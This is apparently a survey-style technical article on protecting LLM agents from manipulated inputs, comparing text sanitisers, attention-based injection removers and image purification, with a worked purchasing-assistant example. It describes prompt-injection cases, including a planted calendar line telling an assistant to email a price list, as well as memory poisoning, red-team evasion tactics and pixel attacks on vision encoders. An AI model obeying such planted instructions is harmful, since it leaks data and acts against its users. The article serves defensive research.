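# Input sanitisation and representation-level verification for AI agents that consume learned embeddings

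## What agents take in as vectors, and where the two kinds of check sit

Input sanitisation and representation-level verification are two ways to protect an AI agent from manipulated material. Sanitisation removes or alters suspect content before the agent uses it, for instance by cutting a hidden command out of a web page. Verification tests the numbers that a model has produced from its input. Agents built on large language models (LLMs) need both because of how they work. They retrieve documents, look at screenshots and exchange data with other agents, so outsiders write much of what they take in. The model must then turn this material into lists of numbers, which no person can read, before acting on it.

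### Embeddings, hidden states and the KV cache

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a trained model called an encoder produces to represent a text, an image or some other input. Training leads the encoder to give inputs with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two vectors, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

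Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose an encoder turns three sentences into these vectors:

- "When is the invoice due?" becomes (3, 4, 0)
- "Payment must arrive by Friday" becomes (4, 3, 0)
- "The canteen serves soup today" becomes (0, 3, 4)

Each vector has length 5, because 3² + 4² = 25. The invoice question and the payment sentence have a similarity of (12 + 12 + 0) / 25 = 0.96. The similarity is (0 + 12 + 0) / 25 = 0.48 for the invoice question and the canteen sentence, and 9 / 25 = 0.36 for the payment and canteen sentences. A document store that uses embeddings embeds the question, compares it with every stored vector in this way and returns the closest records, here the payment sentence. Similarity doesn't measure truth, however. A false sentence such as "Payment must go to our new account by Friday" could get nearly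 the same numbers as the genuine one, and the search would be just as likely to return it.

A language model also computes vectors internally. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token an embedding, and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers, each of which updates the vector at every token position. The vector at one layer and position is called a hidden state, or activation. Because each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, the hidden state at the end of a passage reflects much of the passage.

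Some of that content is readable with simple tools. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes a finding by Arditi and colleagues (2024) that one pattern in a model's internal representations governs refusal. Subtracting the pattern made models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. If refusal is represented this simply, it is plausible that signs of manipulation are too.

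The KV cache is a by-product of the same computation. At each network layer, the model derives two further vectors from every token, a key and a value. It compares later tokens with the keys to determine how much of each earlier value to use. The model stores the keys and values to avoid recomputing them, and one agent can pass this cache to another, which then continues roughly as if it had read the text itself.

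### An agent, and one example to follow

Shahriar and colleagues define an LLM agent as a system whose central decision module is an LLM that plans, calls tools, acts in an outside environment and adjusts its next actions to what it observes. They break its work into a loop of eight stages: perception, retrieval, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation and reflection. Simple agents skip some of these. Memory is outside the loop and persists between rounds, often as a store of embeddings that the agent searches and adds to.

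Agent security differs from chatbot security because an agent runs in a loop. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop in two parts. The agent updates its beliefs with the latest observation, then derives its next intention from those new beliefs and the user's goal. "Belief" here means the picture of the situation that the agent has assembled from its context. An observation that distorts this picture at the third iteration is still part of it at the tenth, when the agent may be spending money.

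For example, someone might ask the assistant in a manufacturing firm's purchasing office to find a new supplier for a pump. The assistant searches a memory store that holds past orders and notes from earlier conversations. It reads suppliers' web pages and takes screenshots of pages whose layout matters. A catalogue service delivers product listings as ready-made embeddings, so the assistant can compare thousands of pumps without reading about each one. A second agent, run by a logistics company, reports on stock and delivery times, sometimes in text and sometimes by handing over its KV cache. The assistant then recommends a supplier or places the order.

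### Where manipulated material can enter

The purchasing assistant has five relevant entry points. They differ in who can write to them and in whether a person or a text filter could inspect a readable original.

| Entry point | In the example | Who can write to it | Readable original behind the vector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text read directly | Web pages, replies from tools | Anyone who can publish or edit the page, or fill a field in the reply | Yes, the text is the input |
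| Retrieved records | Past orders, saved notes | Staff who add documents, and users whose conversations the agent saves | Usually, if the store keeps the text beside the vector |
| Encoded images and sensor data | Screenshots, a warehouse camera | The page's owner, advertisers, anyone who can alter the scene | Yes, but a harmful change may be invisible in it |
| Ready-made embeddings | The catalogue feed | The supplier of the feed, and anyone who can alter it on the way | Only if the supplier also delivers the source |
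| Hidden states from other agents | The logistics agent's KV cache | The other agent's operator, and indirectly anyone whose text that agent read | Not on the receiving side, unless the sender adds the text |

An attacker who works through text often controls only a small part of what the agent reads. *PIPES* (2026) models an adversary who controls one component of a tool's reply while the user's request, the agent's instructions and the rest of the reply stay fixed. A pump seller, for example, writes only the product description. The paper distinguishes narrow fields such as names, prices and tags from open-ended content such as emails and web pages. This distinction is useful because a system can reject a price that is not a number, but no such rule exists for a paragraph of sales copy.

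Outsiders can add records to an agent's memory even without permission to write to it. Shahriar and colleagues report an attack that used ordinary queries to put poisoned records (entries planted so that the agent will later retrieve and trust them) into a shared memory.

*A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025) describes a perception layer that converts images, audio and text into internal representations, and warns that an error there can pass unnoticed into reasoning and action. Attackers may also gain physical access to sensors. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) lists data poisoning, environmental noise and biased observations among the risks of perception. Only data poisoning needs an attacker, so a check on a warehouse camera will have to handle dirt on the lens as well as deliberate tampering.

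Ready-made embeddings and handed-over hidden states are the difficult cases, because the receiver may have only the numbers. Existing surveys of the field also leave them out. Shahriar and colleagues sorted 74 attack papers by entry point and found that 56.8% of the attacks came through the conversation itself, meaning the user's query or the system prompt. Tool replies appeared in 24 papers, observations of the environment in 20, retrieved documents in 17 and messages between agents in 5. None of their eight categories covers vectors that arrive already made. They attribute the focus on conversation partly to convenience, since it is the easiest entry point to study. The counts therefore reflect where researchers have looked, and a low count is not evidence that an entry point is safe.

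How much an agent should trust a source is a separate question from who can write to it. Shi and colleagues rank system prompts and authenticated users highest. They then rank retrieved text by the authority of the document (an internal knowledge base above the open internet) and returned values by whether they come from an internal source or a third party. Unverified third-party input comes last. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, gives the environment the lowest trust of six classes of actor, but observes that most agent implementations implicitly treat it as highly trusted. This is partly because screenshots, files and tool output all end up in one context with no record of where each came from. Embeddings make this worse, because a vector has no record of its origin unless the system attaches one.

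### Sanitisers and verifiers

A sanitiser works on the input. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection (instructions planted in content that an agent reads while working for someone else), tests several such defences. One wraps each observation in markers that state its origin, without changing the wording. Another paraphrases the text before the agent reads it. A third sends every untrusted observation to a separate safety model and replaces whatever that model flags with a fixed placeholder. *VIGIL* (2026) sanitises tool descriptions more selectively. It rewrites each description to keep the facts about what the tool does and removes commands and false urgency. On the pump seller's page, it would reduce "buyers must order here before consulting other suppliers" to a plain account of what the seller offers.

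A verifier checks the vectors that an encoder or model produces from the input. For a stored record, it might re-encode the text and compare the result with the stored vector. For the agent's own hidden states, the usual tool is a probe, a small classifier, most often linear, trained on hidden states from harmless and manipulated inputs. The probe gives each new hidden state a score.

*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) sets a goal for handling adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to induce errors. The goal is to limit how far a perturbed observation can reshape the agent's belief state before it spreads into later reasoning and action. A sanitiser serves this goal by shrinking the perturbation before the belief state shifts, and a verifier by measuring the shift afterwards, ideally before the agent acts.

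One reason to use both kinds of check is that a sanitiser cannot measure how content affects the model. Shi and colleagues note that sanitisation depends on malicious intent being visible in the input's own features, which it often isn't. Xu and colleagues point out that an adversary can distort an agent's beliefs with fabricated or selectively chosen evidence that contains no instructions, so a filter for commands would not detect it. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a true and properly sourced qualification can pass factuality checks and still reverse a correct decision. For the purchasing assistant, this might be an accurate remark that the best supplier once delivered late, placed where it outweighs ten years of punctual deliveries. A sanitiser would not remove that remark, and it shouldn't, because the remark is true.

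Text filters cannot inspect attacks carried in an image's pixels, because the payload is never text. In one such attack, described in a survey by Shahriar and colleagues, small changes to the pixels of a web page misled five agents more than 96% of the time. The survey also describes an attack on an agent's own database that had an average success rate of 84.3%. It worked because the retriever and the safety filter used different internal representations, so the filter treated prompts that retrieved harmful knowledge as harmless.

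Verifiers have the opposite weakness. A probe responds to whatever separated harmless from manipulated examples in its training data, so an attack that moves the hidden states in another direction can get an ordinary score. A detector fitted only to normal inputs needs no attack examples, but it misses attacks that stay within the normal range and flags unusual but harmless inputs. For example, Shahriar and colleagues report that the memory attack through ordinary queries evaded both embedding-level and prompt-level detection. This result also shows that combining two checks helps less when both miss the same attacks.

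Measuring effects is also a problem because an agent *should* change its mind when it learns something relevant. News that a supplier has gone bankrupt will rightly overturn the recommendation, and a verifier that rejects every large shift would block that change. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* suggests testing defences on adversarial qualifications paired with genuinely informative updates. This seems the right test for a verifier of beliefs, since a verifier that scores well on manipulated inputs alone might be detecting surprise rather than manipulation.

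Chu argues formally for spreading checks across representations. He divides an agent into seven layers of attack surface, each with its own representation, such as tokens, embeddings or structured replies from tools. (These are layers of the whole system, not the network layers inside a model.) A check that reads only one representation, such as a filter on tool replies, receives the same input with and without an attack whose payload is only in another, such as an embedding. Its chance of detecting that attack is therefore no better than the baseline.

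The proof is sound, but the result depends almost entirely on its assumptions. Real attacks seldom keep to one representation. A poisoned record usually starts as text, so a text filter can at least examine it before it is embedded. The proposition applies fully to ready-made embeddings and caches handed over without their source, where a text sanitiser contributes nothing.

The model computes its output from its hidden states, so anything that changes the agent's next output has to pass through them, whichever entry point it used. A probe on hidden states is therefore downstream of all five entry points. Whether a particular probe detects a particular change depends on what its makers fitted it to, and has to be tested.

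Most published defences act early in this chain. Shahriar and colleagues' survey covers 92 papers that propose or evaluate a defence, and in 72 of them the main defence acts before the model computes anything. Input sanitisation or filtering appears in 29 of the 92 (31.5%), making it the third most common approach after a second language model that monitors inputs and proposed actions (53.3%) and limits on what the agent is allowed to do (32.6%). Shahriar and colleagues rate input filters as low in overhead but weak against well-disguised indirect injections. Their ten types of defence include no category for tests of embeddings or hidden states, and they call probing refusal signals in a running agent an open problem. The imbalance is consistent with the fact that text filters came ready to use, while access to hidden states required control of the model.

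### Measuring whether a check works

Five measures recur in the evidence on both sanitisers and verifiers.

- Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. If 30 of 200 attempts get the assistant to order from the wrong supplier, the rate is 15%.
- Utility is how well the agent does its legitimate tasks with the defence switched on. An assistant that completes 85 of 100 ordinary purchases has a utility of 85%.
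- A threshold is the score above which a check flags an input. With a threshold of 0.7, the check flags a page that scores 0.72 and lets through one that scores 0.65.
- False alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that a check flags. Twenty flags on 1,000 harmless pages make 2%.
- AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless input; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two attacks score 0.9 and 0.6 and two harmless pages score 0.7 and 0.2, the attack has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75.

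AUROC describes the ranking across all thresholds, but a working system has to pick one. Raising the threshold lowers the false alarm rate but lets more attacks through. Even a low rate can produce many false alarms. An assistant that reads 5,000 harmless passages a day at a false alarm rate of 2% produces 100 false alarms daily, which a person or another system has to handle.

Of the five measures, attack success rate needs the most careful reading because its definition varies from paper to paper. Shahriar and colleagues found that 66 of 86 papers on threats report it, or an equivalent score, as their main result. For AgentPoison, an attack on agents' memory and knowledge stores, the rate is 81.2% if success means that the agent retrieves a poisoned record and 62.6% if it means that the whole attack succeeds. On WASP, a benchmark for web agents, up to 85.7% of attacks succeeded at an intermediate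 stage and 16.7% from end to end. Only 19 of the 66 papers also report utility under the same attack.

The survey reports that one defence, IPIGuard, has an attack success rate below 1% and a utility of 67.7% on harmless tasks. To judge that trade-off, we also need to know how many of those tasks the same agent completed without the defence.

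## Cleaning text before the agent reads or stores it

Suppose a buyer asks the purchasing assistant, "What do I need for Thursday's supplier visit?" The assistant calls its calendar tool, which returns an entry with two requests in its free-text description. A colleague wrote "Please bring your laptop." Someone outside the firm, who could edit the shared invitation, added a line telling any AI assistant to email the firm's price list to an outside address. A good cleaner would remove the email request and keep the laptop request, which answers the buyer's question.

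Both lines are requests, so grammar alone can't separate them. Cleaning methods instead rely on which field the text is in, whom it addresses, how a model responds to it, or whether it serves the user's task. The computation they need ranges from checking a fixed list of fields to making an extra call to a large model for every tool reply.

### Keeping only the fields the task needs

The simplest defence is to withhold the description altogether. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, observe that tools usually return more than the agent needs. An agent sending an email needs one address, but a contacts tool may also return a phone number, a postal address and a comments field that an attacker can write in.

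Before each tool call, their ParseData module prompts a model to specify the data it expects, their format, and their limits. For instance, a date must follow a fixed pattern, and an age must be between 0 and 120. When the tool replies, the model extracts only the data that meet this specification. If the buyer had asked when the visit starts, ParseData would pass on the time and discard the description, along with both requests.

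It can't do that for the question about what to bring, because the answer is in the description. For long text of this kind, Yu and colleagues add a module called CheckTool, which shows the text to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. The laptop request doesn't trigger a call, because the agent has no tool for carrying laptops. The email request does, so CheckTool either rejects the reply or has the model remove whatever caused the call.

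A developer who knows a tool well can write the list of permitted fields into ordinary code, which takes almost no compute to run. ParseData works with tools that nobody has described in advance, but it needs extra model calls to do so. Its main saving is that it requires no training.

Yu and colleagues tested the modules on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office tasks in banking, Slack, travel and general workspace settings, where the attacker's text arrives in tool replies. The agents ran on gpt-oss-120b, Llama-3.1-70b and qwen3-32b. With both modules on, average attack success was below 1%, and they describe average utility under attack as moderate. They also rank defences by "risk", which is attack success divided by utility under attack. Together the modules score 0.2% to 1%, compared with 3% to 6% for the best alternative tested. This ratio can hide a large loss of usefulness, because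 an agent that completes only one task in ten but never obeys an attacker gets a perfect risk score of zero.

### Deleting words addressed to an AI

*CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) uses a small classifier to mark each token of a tool reply that belongs to an instruction for an AI system, then deletes the marked tokens. It would delete the email request, which addresses an assistant, and keep the laptop request, which addresses a person.

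The classifier doesn't have to decide whether an instruction is malicious. That judgement depends on context, and Das and colleagues blame it for the high false alarm rates of ordinary injection detectors. A false alarm also does less harm here because it removes only a few words, whereas one from a detector that blocks whole replies stops the agent. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, one such detector stopped every attack but, when there was no attack, reduced utility from 69.07% to 7.22%.

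Changing the question also makes training easier, because the classifier can learn without malicious examples. It was trained on 4,000 ordinary samples of instructions and tool use, labelled by GPT-4, and lowered attack success from 34.67% to 5.80%. A comparable model trained to recognise malicious injections lowered it only to 21.92%. An extended version of the classifier, trained on more than 5,000 additional synthetic tool replies containing injections, lowered it to 3.48%.

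The classifier is deliberately weak. It has 279 million parameters and can't follow instructions, so an attacker can't control it by planting instructions in the text. A more capable model would read the text better but might also follow the instructions in it. Das and colleagues demonstrate this with their own GPT-4 labeller. A planted text caused it to leave the real injection unmarked.

They also ran a red-teaming study in which expert attackers had the email agent's source code and could see which words the sanitiser deleted. The attackers succeeded in 2.82% of attempts, compared with 34.37% when there was no defence. Two kinds of attack succeeded. One exploited the way the classifier splits words, and retraining stopped the examples found. The other presented the request as a compliance rule instead of a command. It succeeded only once, but it also got past the retrained version. The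 retrained version's attack success rate of 1.69% was measured on attacks written against its predecessor, so it doesn't show how the new version would do against attackers who could study it.

### Locating planted text through attention

*PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model's attention weights to find instructions in long documents. These weights measure how heavily the model draws on each earlier token when it computes the next one. The method tells Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to follow any instructions in the text. This does no harm because the model produces only one token and has no tools. The tokens that receive the most attention are probably part of the instructions it was about to follow.

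Each layer of the model has several attention heads, and each head has its own weights. For every token in the text, PISanitizer averages the weights over the heads within each layer and keeps the highest layer average:

score of a token = maximum over layers of (average over heads of its attention weight)

In a model with two layers of two heads, a token in the email request might get weights of 0.01 and 0.01 in one layer, and 0.10 and 0.06 in the other. The layer averages are 0.01 and 0.08, so its score is 0.08. Averaging over all four heads would give 0.045, because the uninformative layer lowers the average.

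The method then smooths the scores along the text, finds the peaks, and merges peaks that lie within ten tokens of each other. If the highest-scoring group exceeds a threshold, PISanitizer deletes it and runs again, up to five times. Making a planted instruction more effective also makes it easier to detect, because it receives more of the model's attention.

When Geng and colleagues replaced the generic command with the user's own question, the model also attended to the passages that answered the question. The sanitiser deleted some of these passages, and utility on clean text fell from 0.59 to 0.42.

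The tests used six datasets from LongBench, a benchmark with inputs of roughly 4,000 to 20,000 tokens. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct doing the user's task, a combination of hand-written attacks succeeded 27% to 97% of the time before cleaning, depending on the dataset, and at most 1% after. Cleaning didn't change utility on any of the six datasets when there was no attack. It also cut the success rate of attacks with a machine-optimised string appended from 82–100% to at most 2%, though a filter for improbable text might also flag those attacks. Results were similar with six other models, including GPT-5. Cleaning took about 1.8 seconds per input. Detectors did much worse on these long texts. Two flagged every clean document, and a third missed between 50% and 99% of the attacks.

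I'd expect the laptop request to be a problem for this method, though.

 

The laptop request is also an instruction, and the procedure doesn't distinguish instructions for people from instructions for machines. Once the email request is gone, the next pass might delete the laptop request. On clean LongBench texts, the method removed fewer than one token on average, but those texts are research papers, government reports, news, encyclopaedia passages and code, which seldom contain the kind of requests that fill calendars and inboxes.

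*Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents Rennervate, a detector trained on attention instead of using a fixed rule. Rennervate records how the first 32 tokens of the agent's response attend to each token of the retrieved text. A network with fewer than a million parameters learns which attention heads and response tokens are informative, then labels each input token as injected or clean. The system averages neighbouring labels and removes the tokens that still look injected. Because the training labels mark only planted text, the detector could learn to keep the laptop request if its clean examples include similar requests.

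The study used a new dataset of 100,000 injected and 10,000 harmless examples. On five open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, attack success fell from 60.8–85.9% to at most 0.2%, with false alarm rates of 0.46% to 2.42%. The utility test used attacked text after cleaning, not clean input. A judge compared the answers with those from the original text, and the scores were 43.6% to 46.8%, where 50% would mean no loss.

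Rennervate transferred less reliably to new tasks. On one unseen pair of tasks, 23.9% of attacks on LLaMA3 still succeeded. On another, which involved grammar correction, the utility score fell as low as 1.9%, partly because injected material remained in the text. Rennervate also needs the model's attention weights, which commercial interfaces generally don't provide. Without them, users would have to run a second, open model to do the cleaning.

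### Having a second model rewrite the reply

A general-purpose model can use the buyer's question to decide what to keep. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) places such a model between the agent and its tools and calls it a tool-output firewall. The firewall receives the user's task and the tool's reply, and rewrites the reply without the suspected injection. Given the question about Thursday, it should keep the laptop request as relevant and drop the email request.

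On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the firewall reduced attack success from 57.69% to 0%. Utility without an attack fell from 83.02% to 74.09%, while utility under attack rose from 50.01% to 69.15% because the agent no longer followed planted instructions. The paper examines nine tasks on which the defended agent repeatedly did worse, attributing seven to the agent's own mistakes and two to the firewall deleting something the task needed.

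They also tried a firewall that strips unnecessary private data from what the agent sends to its tools. In the calendar example, it might remove the price list from an email that has nothing to do with the buyer's question. Alone, it left attack success at 18.15%. Adding it to the output firewall did not improve security on this benchmark and reduced utility without an attack to 58.41%, because it also removed details that the tools needed.

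Rewriting requires a model call for every tool reply, even when there is no attack. On AgentDojo, the defended system produced 2.67 times as many output tokens as the undefended one. The rewriting model also processes the attacker's text and can follow instructions, so it is exposed to the kind of attack that the small CommandSans classifier avoids.

### Rewriting only when untrusted text drives the action

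*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) reduces this drawback by waiting until the agent proposes a privileged action, meaning one with serious or irreversible effects, such as sending a message or writing a file. Reading the calendar and telling the buyer to bring a laptop involve no such action, so the system leaves the text unchanged. If the agent proposes to email the price list, the system tests whether the buyer's request or the calendar entry prompted the proposal.

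It does this by leaving out one piece of the context at a time. For a piece X, a proposed action Y and the full context C, the influence of X is

Δ(X) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

divided by the number of tokens in Y. Suppose the proposed email call is 20 tokens long and has a log-probability of −10. Without the buyer's request, the log-probability is −14, so the request has an influence of 4 / 20 = 0.2. Without the calendar entry it is −50, giving the entry an influence of 40 / 20 = 2. The entry dominates, so the system intervenes.

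The system flags an untrusted piece of text if its influence exceeds that of the user's request minus a margin τ. The default is τ = 0. With larger values, the system flags more text, until it is cleaning everything.

A second model, given the user's request and the proposed action, then rewrites the flagged entry. The system also blanks out the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading the entry, and the agent decides again. Without blanking, the old reasoning could still lead the agent to send the email. Averaged over models and attacks, the attack success rate was 0.29% with this step and 1.75% without it.

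Commercial interfaces often don't expose the probabilities that this test needs, so Kim and colleagues estimate them with a smaller open model, Gemma-3-12B-IT. They tested the full system on DoomArena, where an adversarial model follows the conversation and plants tailored instructions in a shop's product catalogue. With Gemini-3-Pro as the agent, attack success fell from 88.87% to 3.65%, and utility without attacks fell from 73.57% to 70.96%. Harmless conversations took 1.38 times as long.

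The paper also derives an upper bound of T × M × exp(−(β + γ)) on the probability that the agent takes any of M possible malicious actions over T steps. Here β is the agent's preference for the user's action over a malicious one when untrusted text is absent, measured as a difference in log-probability, and γ is the extra margin by which the cleaned text favours the user's action. With 10 steps, 5 malicious actions and β + γ = 8, the bound is about 1.7%. With β + γ = 3, it exceeds 1 and is useless. The bound doesn't show that cleaning will succeed, because a positive γ assumes that the rewriting worked.

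Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might spread influence across several pieces of text so that none of them dominates, and they advise against relying on the system alone.

### Cleaning before storage

Fewer methods suit text that the assistant saves for later. CausalArmor requires a proposed action, and a saved note may not lead to one for months. ParseData and the output firewall need a task to judge relevance, but nobody yet knows what the note will be used for. CommandSans and PISanitizer need only the text, so they fit this stage better. The system should compute the embedding after cleaning, since otherwise the stored vector would still reflect the deleted words. Keeping the original where the agent can't read it would also be sensible, because a wrong deletion affects every later use of the record.

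### How far to trust the scores

The papers' own measurements, in percent except where a cell gives another scale, are as follows.

| Method | Benchmark and agent's model | Attack success, undefended → defended | Utility with no attack, undefended → defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommandSans, extended version | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 34.67 → 3.48 | 69.07 → 77.32 |
| CommandSans, extended version | AgentDojo, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.95 → 0.74 | 88.66 → 84.54 |
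| CommandSans, extended version | AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.02 → 0.84 | 79.38 → 74.23 |
| PISanitizer | LongBench question answering (HotpotQA), Llama-3.1-8B | 66 → 1 | 0.59 → 0.59 (scale of 0 to 1) |
| Rennervate | Its authors' dataset, LLaMA3-8B | 60.8 → 0.2 | False alarm rate of 0.84 instead |
| Output firewall | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 57.69 → 0 | 83.02 → 74.09 |
| Output firewall | Agent Security Bench, GPT-4o | 68.75 → 16.33 | 72.83 → 64.25 |
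| CausalArmor | DoomArena, Gemini-3-Pro | 88.87 → 3.65 | 73.57 → 70.96 |

Comparing rows is risky even when the benchmark is the same. Das and colleagues report an undefended attack success rate of 34.67% for GPT-4o on AgentDojo, while Bhagwatkar and colleagues report 57.69% for the same model, benchmark and named attack. The averaging method alone can make a large difference. Das and colleagues' rates range from 11.43% to 92.38% across the four settings, and weighting the settings equally would raise the overall rate from 34.67% to 47.2%.

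Small changes in utility are also hard to interpret. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks, so each is worth about one percentage point. GPT-4o completed eight more tasks with CommandSans than without it. Deleting text is unlikely to have made the agent better, so a difference of several tasks may well be chance, including the four or five tasks lost on the other two models.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues, whose own defence scores so well, argue that the benchmarks are partly responsible. On AgentDojo, some injections overwrite information that the task needs, such as the amounts on a bill, so the agent fails even if it ignores the attacker. Some scoring rules are also too rigid. One requires a recipient to have exactly one new message, so an agent that sends the right message plus another fails. Fixing these faults raised GPT-4o's utility under attack, with no defence in place, from 60.87% to 72.19%.

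Agent Security Bench has a more serious flaw. It counts an attack as successful if the agent calls an attacker's tool, but it also forces those tools into the set the agent uses. When the agent could choose its own tools, undefended attack success fell from 73.58% to 9.25%. The benchmark's utility measure checks only whether the agent called certain tools, so an agent can get a perfect score by calling all of them. InjecAgent, another common benchmark, doesn't measure utility, and only 8.3% of its basic attacks succeeded against undefended GPT-4o. Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend dropping both benchmarks.

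This affects other papers' evidence too. Das and colleagues report a fall from 70.25% to an estimated 0% on Agent Security Bench, but the forced tools may account for most of the starting figure. Geng and colleagues report a fall from 37% to 2% on InjecAgent, but this doesn't show how useful the defended agent would be.

The benchmark's attacks are also weak. Bhagwatkar and colleagues started with these, then tried more deceptive attacks, and finally attacks adapted to the defence. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, the attack success rate against their firewall rose from 0 to 30% over this sequence. Against PromptArmor, a defence that has a model find and remove injections, it ended at 75.5%. The abstract's claim of "perfect security" therefore holds only for some fixed attacks, since those in Agent Security Bench still succeeded 16.33% of the time.

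### Wanted instructions and false statements

Sometimes the user wants the agent to follow instructions in the data. The buyer might say, "Do whatever Maria put in the calendar entry," and Maria might have written, "Assistant, book a taxi for nine." CommandSans would delete her line, because it removes anything addressed to an AI and doesn't receive the buyer's request. PISanitizer could delete it for a similar reason. The output firewall does receive the request and could keep the line, but it would have to identify which instructions are Maria's. If the planted email request sits below hers in the same description, the text alone may not show who wrote each one, so the system needs a record of who wrote what.

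Das and colleagues found no significant loss of utility when they deleted instructions addressed to AI systems. That is plausible for agents whose tools return ordinary data, but less likely to hold for a coding agent that takes its working rules from project files.

The opposite failure occurs when a false statement contains no instruction. Suppose the outsider had written, "The supplier's bank account has changed," followed by a new number. ParseData would accept the number if it had the right number of digits. CommandSans would detect no text addressed to anyone, and PISanitizer would detect little that a model could obey. The output firewall would probably keep the line as relevant to a payment. CausalArmor might detect that the entry was driving the payment, but its rewriting step removes instructions and preserves facts, which this statement appears to be.

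Some published results support this. CommandSans barely reduced attack success on the code questions in BIPIA, a benchmark of injections in emails, tables, news and code. The rate fell from 35.5% to 35.0%, or to 33.0% with the extended version. Das and colleagues found that CommandSans had neutralised the instructions correctly but left the malicious code in place. To catch a false bank account, the system has to compare it with other information, such as the supplier's earlier invoices or the other passages that a search retrieves.

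## Cleaning images and sensor data before they are encoded

A seller could alter the photo of a pump so slightly that a buyer wouldn't notice, but a purchasing assistant given a screenshot of the page would mistake the pump for the model the buyer asked for. The screenshot may contain no planted sentence to delete, so an image cleaner has to undo the change to the photo. It has to do this without knowing which pixels the seller altered and without blurring the part number printed beside the photo.

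### How a tiny change moves an embedding a long way

A digital image stores the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel as numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers describe the strength of an attack by its budget, the most it may change any of these numbers. A budget of 1/255 allows each number to go up or down by at most 1, a change nobody can see.

Changing each pixel value by at most one step on the 0–255 scale is enough to defeat CLIP, a widely used pair of encoders for images and text. CLIP recognises a picture by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of captions such as "This is a photo of a dog" and choosing the most similar caption. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu, 2026) reports that attacks with this budget of 1/255 reduced CLIP's accuracy from 83.9% to 0.7% on photos of food, and from 87.4% to 1.0% on breeds of cats and dogs.

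Such small changes work because their effects on the embedding add up. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 brightness numbers, three for each pixel. Suppose one entry of the embedding were a weighted sum of these numbers, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. If every number changed by 1/255 in a random direction, the effects would mostly cancel out and the entry would move by about 0.015. If each change instead had the same sign as its weight, the entry would move by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9, nearly 400 times as far. Real encoders are more complicated than a sum, but the effects of small changes add up in the same way.

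*SmoothShift* (Chen, Ouyang and Wu, 2026) traced the effect of attacked images through vision-language models, which are language models that read images through an encoder. The gap between the hidden states of a clean image and its attacked version grew from layer to layer in the encoder and persisted in the language model. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, fell from 71.1% on the full clean test set to 4.4% on 500 attacked images. An assistant that saves an attacked image to its memory can be misled again whenever it retrieves the image.

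### Compression, blur and small shifts

The remedies that need the least computation degrade the whole image slightly, in the hope of damaging the attack more than the content. They include JPEG compression, blurring, adding noise and reducing the number of brightness levels.

JPEG describes each 8 × 8 block of pixels as a mixture of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. If the rounding step is 10, a strength of 41 becomes 40. Rounding removes an attack that raises the strength to 43, which also becomes 40, but not one that raises it to 46, which becomes 50. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested how much of JPEG's protection against attacks this rounding explains. The share of changes that rounding should remove correlated only weakly with the accuracy that JPEG preserved (0.19 on TextVQA and 0.26 on shop pages).

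Attackers can also prepare for compression. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which JPEG compression cut the attack success rate on Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 21.6%. The rate rose to 53.3% when the attackers accounted for the compression.

SmoothShift adds a remedy based on how encoders divide an image into square patches and turn each patch into a vector. In the model LLaVA-1.5, the patches are 14 pixels wide. Chen and colleagues found that shifting an attacked image by three pixels restored the correct answer, but shifting it by 14 did not. A 14-pixel shift leaves every pixel in the same position within its patch, so the attack evidently depends on those positions. The same pattern appeared in all three model families they tested.

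SmoothShift smooths each image with one of three randomly chosen filters that average neighbouring pixels, then shifts, rotates or rescales the result. It needs no training or extra model calls. On TextVQA images attacked with a perturbation budget of 4/255, it raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy from 4.4% to 56.2% and LLaVA-1.5-7B's from 10.9% to 42.4%. Most of the gain came from the second step, with LLaVA scoring 40.4% with that step alone and 29.2% with smoothing alone.

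This treatment reduces accuracy most on tasks that require reading text. Qwen lost 4.2 points on clean TextVQA images but only 1.4 on VQAv2, a set of general questions about photographs. SmoothShift helps most against attackers who don't know about it. When Chen and colleagues designed the attack to account for the range of random settings, accuracy fell but stayed above that of the undefended model.

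### Drowning the change in noise

Diffusion purification adds noise to the incoming picture up to a chosen level, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and passes the reconstruction to the agent in place of the original. A diffusion model is an image generator that has learned to turn noise into natural-looking pictures in small steps.

The noisy picture is a mixture:

noisy picture = a × original + b × random noise, where a² + b² = 1

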